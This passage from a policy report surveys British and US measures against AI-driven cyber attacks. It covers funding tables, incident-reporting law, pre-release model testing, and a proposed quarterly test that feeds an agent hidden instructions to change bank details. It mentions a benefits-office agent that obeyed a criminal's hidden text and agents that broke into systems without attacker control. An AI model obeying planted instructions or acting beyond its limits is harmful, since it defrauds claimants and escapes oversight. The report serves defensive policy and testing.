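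Finally, the agency should set a date for revising the plan. An annual review would be too slow, given how quickly AISI has found models' hacking skills to be improving. The agency should also revise the plan whenever its supplier changes the model, because an update can alter how the agent responds to hidden text even if the agency's own software stays the same. Governments have trouble keeping to such dates. Britain's security minister promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. In early November, it had still not been published.

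### Britain's October money

In October 2026 the British government announced a large package for AI and cyber security. Its purposes and sums appear in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and in reports by Infosecurity Magazine and Professional Security (2026):

| Measure | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
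| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Develop AI agents for defence, including a £25 million fund for British innovators |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigate and respond to AI agents that get out of control |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Test models, study their risks and develop technical standards |
| Public-sector defences | £24 million | Strengthen them with advanced AI |

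These sums total £314 million. The £154 million for cyber defences also mentioned in the Budget is probably the money for the NERV Centre, the Cyber Shield and public-sector defences, which adds up to exactly that amount.

The NERV Centre, which will be part of the NCSC, has the clearest task, because Britain already has experience finding flaws and warning their owners. The NCSC sent organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about the PHP flaws alone. But the new centre could find more flaws than their owners can fix. For example, if a hospital with one technician already receives 200 alerts a month, another 100 won't help unless someone tells the technician which five to deal with first.

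The Cyber Shield is more ambitious and less clearly defined. When the security minister, Dan Jarvis, introduced it in April, he called it a "generational endeavour" and described AI that would find and repair vulnerabilities "at machine speed". The October money pays for a first phase and for preliminary work on a regulatory sandbox, a set of temporary rules under which companies could try out defensive agents in critical infrastructure. These agents would need wide access to the systems they protect, so an attacker who fooled one could do more damage than the fraudster in the benefits office. GAO's options on human approval and fallbacks are therefore as relevant to this programme as to any American one.

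James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, welcomed the package but said that nobody yet knew when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight. He also objected that most of the money goes to national defences, while many attacks begin with an employee's mistake. His company sells employee training, which gives him a commercial interest in the second objection, but his question about oversight is a good one.

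The National Agentic Security Unit is a response to the summer's break-ins by AI agents that no attacker controlled. It could give victims such as Hugging Face and Services Australia one place to call and keep the necessary contacts at AI developers. It is less clear whether the unit would help the benefits office, whose agent obeyed a criminal. In the first hour, staff may not know whether an agent was hijacked or went wrong by itself, so the unit should accept both kinds of case and sort them later. Narayan said that the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would work together on ways to contain agents, which might settle the division of labour.

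The government also plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would extend regulation to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' computer systems. Regulated organisations would have to give initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The amendments are meant to address AI-powered attacks and the loss of control over AI. Narayan said they would include measures to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and to ensure that someone can properly review serious AI incidents.

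Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, said that the effect of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how the law defines "frontier" and "incident". If the law defined an incident as requiring a loss, the benefits office wouldn't have to report a hidden instruction that its agent followed but a bank happened to block, even though that near miss would be just as useful a warning to others. Swaelens also wants companies to monitor their agents while they run, since nobody can report an incident they haven't noticed. He cited the Medicare breach as an example. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks supported incident reporting but warned against heavy-handed regulation. Richard Wainwright of Okta wanted the Bill to consider kill switches for agents. A kill switch would help the benefits office only if someone had also planned what to do about the letters.

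### Duties, access and results

The United States has stricter rules than Britain for government agencies, and through FedRAMP these rules also affect cloud companies that want government business. For everyone else, it relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. In November 2026, members of President Trump's AI task force were still discussing how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks. They also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Britain intends to require some reporting by law, but in October it had only announced its AI amendments. The EU has the most extensive written requirements, though many do not apply yet.

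The United States is better placed than Britain to get access to models before release because most of the leading developers are American. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in 2026 to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. In June President Trump also ordered a system for developers to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The White House had also restricted an Anthropic model through export controls and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Gold reported that many in the industry found these measures haphazard and called for more consistent rules.

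Britain needs permission from the US government and developers to test frontier models. The Trump administration had blocked foreign testing bodies from accessing them, but Narayan announced in October that AISI had resumed tests, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The £120 million can pay for more researchers and better simulated networks, but it can't buy access to a model that the US government or the developer withholds. A future dispute could leave Britain's testers with only older or freely downloadable models.

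The measures have reached very different stages:

| Measure | Stage | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| US three-day repair limit | Issued in June 2026, applies from 7 December | CISA's estimate of how many flaws it affects |
| US collaboration playbook | Published in January 2025 | Exercises helped to shape it, which isn't a test of the finished version |
| US AI-ISAC | Announced in July 2025, under discussion in February 2026 | None |
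| Gold Eagle | Launched in July 2026 | No figures at the launch |
| British code of practice | Published in January 2025, voluntary | No measured effect on attacks |
| British vulnerability monitoring | Operating | Repair time down from 50 days to eight, by the government's account |
| AISI's model tests | Operating, with more money from October 2026 | Published findings, such as those on Zero Energy |
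| NERV Centre, Cyber Shield and National Agentic Security Unit | Funded in October 2026 | None yet |
| AI amendments to the British Bill | Announced in October 2026 | None yet |

Even the best of this evidence doesn't show whether governments prevented attacks. Faster repairs should reduce break-ins, but the British government hasn't shown by how much, and AISI's findings show what models can do but not whether that knowledge has made anyone safer. Governments could learn more by introducing new measures in a random order. Suppose the NERV Centre began with 50 of 100 similar hospitals, chosen at random, and added the rest a year later. The difference in break-ins between the two groups during that year would be a fair estimate of the centre's effect. Serious break-ins may be too rare to show a difference among 100 hospitals, but it would be easy to compare how long their vulnerabilities stay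 open.

The benefits office can test itself much sooner. Four times a year, a security team could send the office's AI agent 100 harmless documents containing hidden instructions to change the bank account on a dummy file. The team would write new documents each time so that the agent couldn't pass by recognising old attacks. It would count how often the agent obeyed and time how long the duty officer took to switch it off. If the agent obeyed 6 times and the switch-off took three hours, the office would learn that its plan had failed before any claimant had missed a payment.
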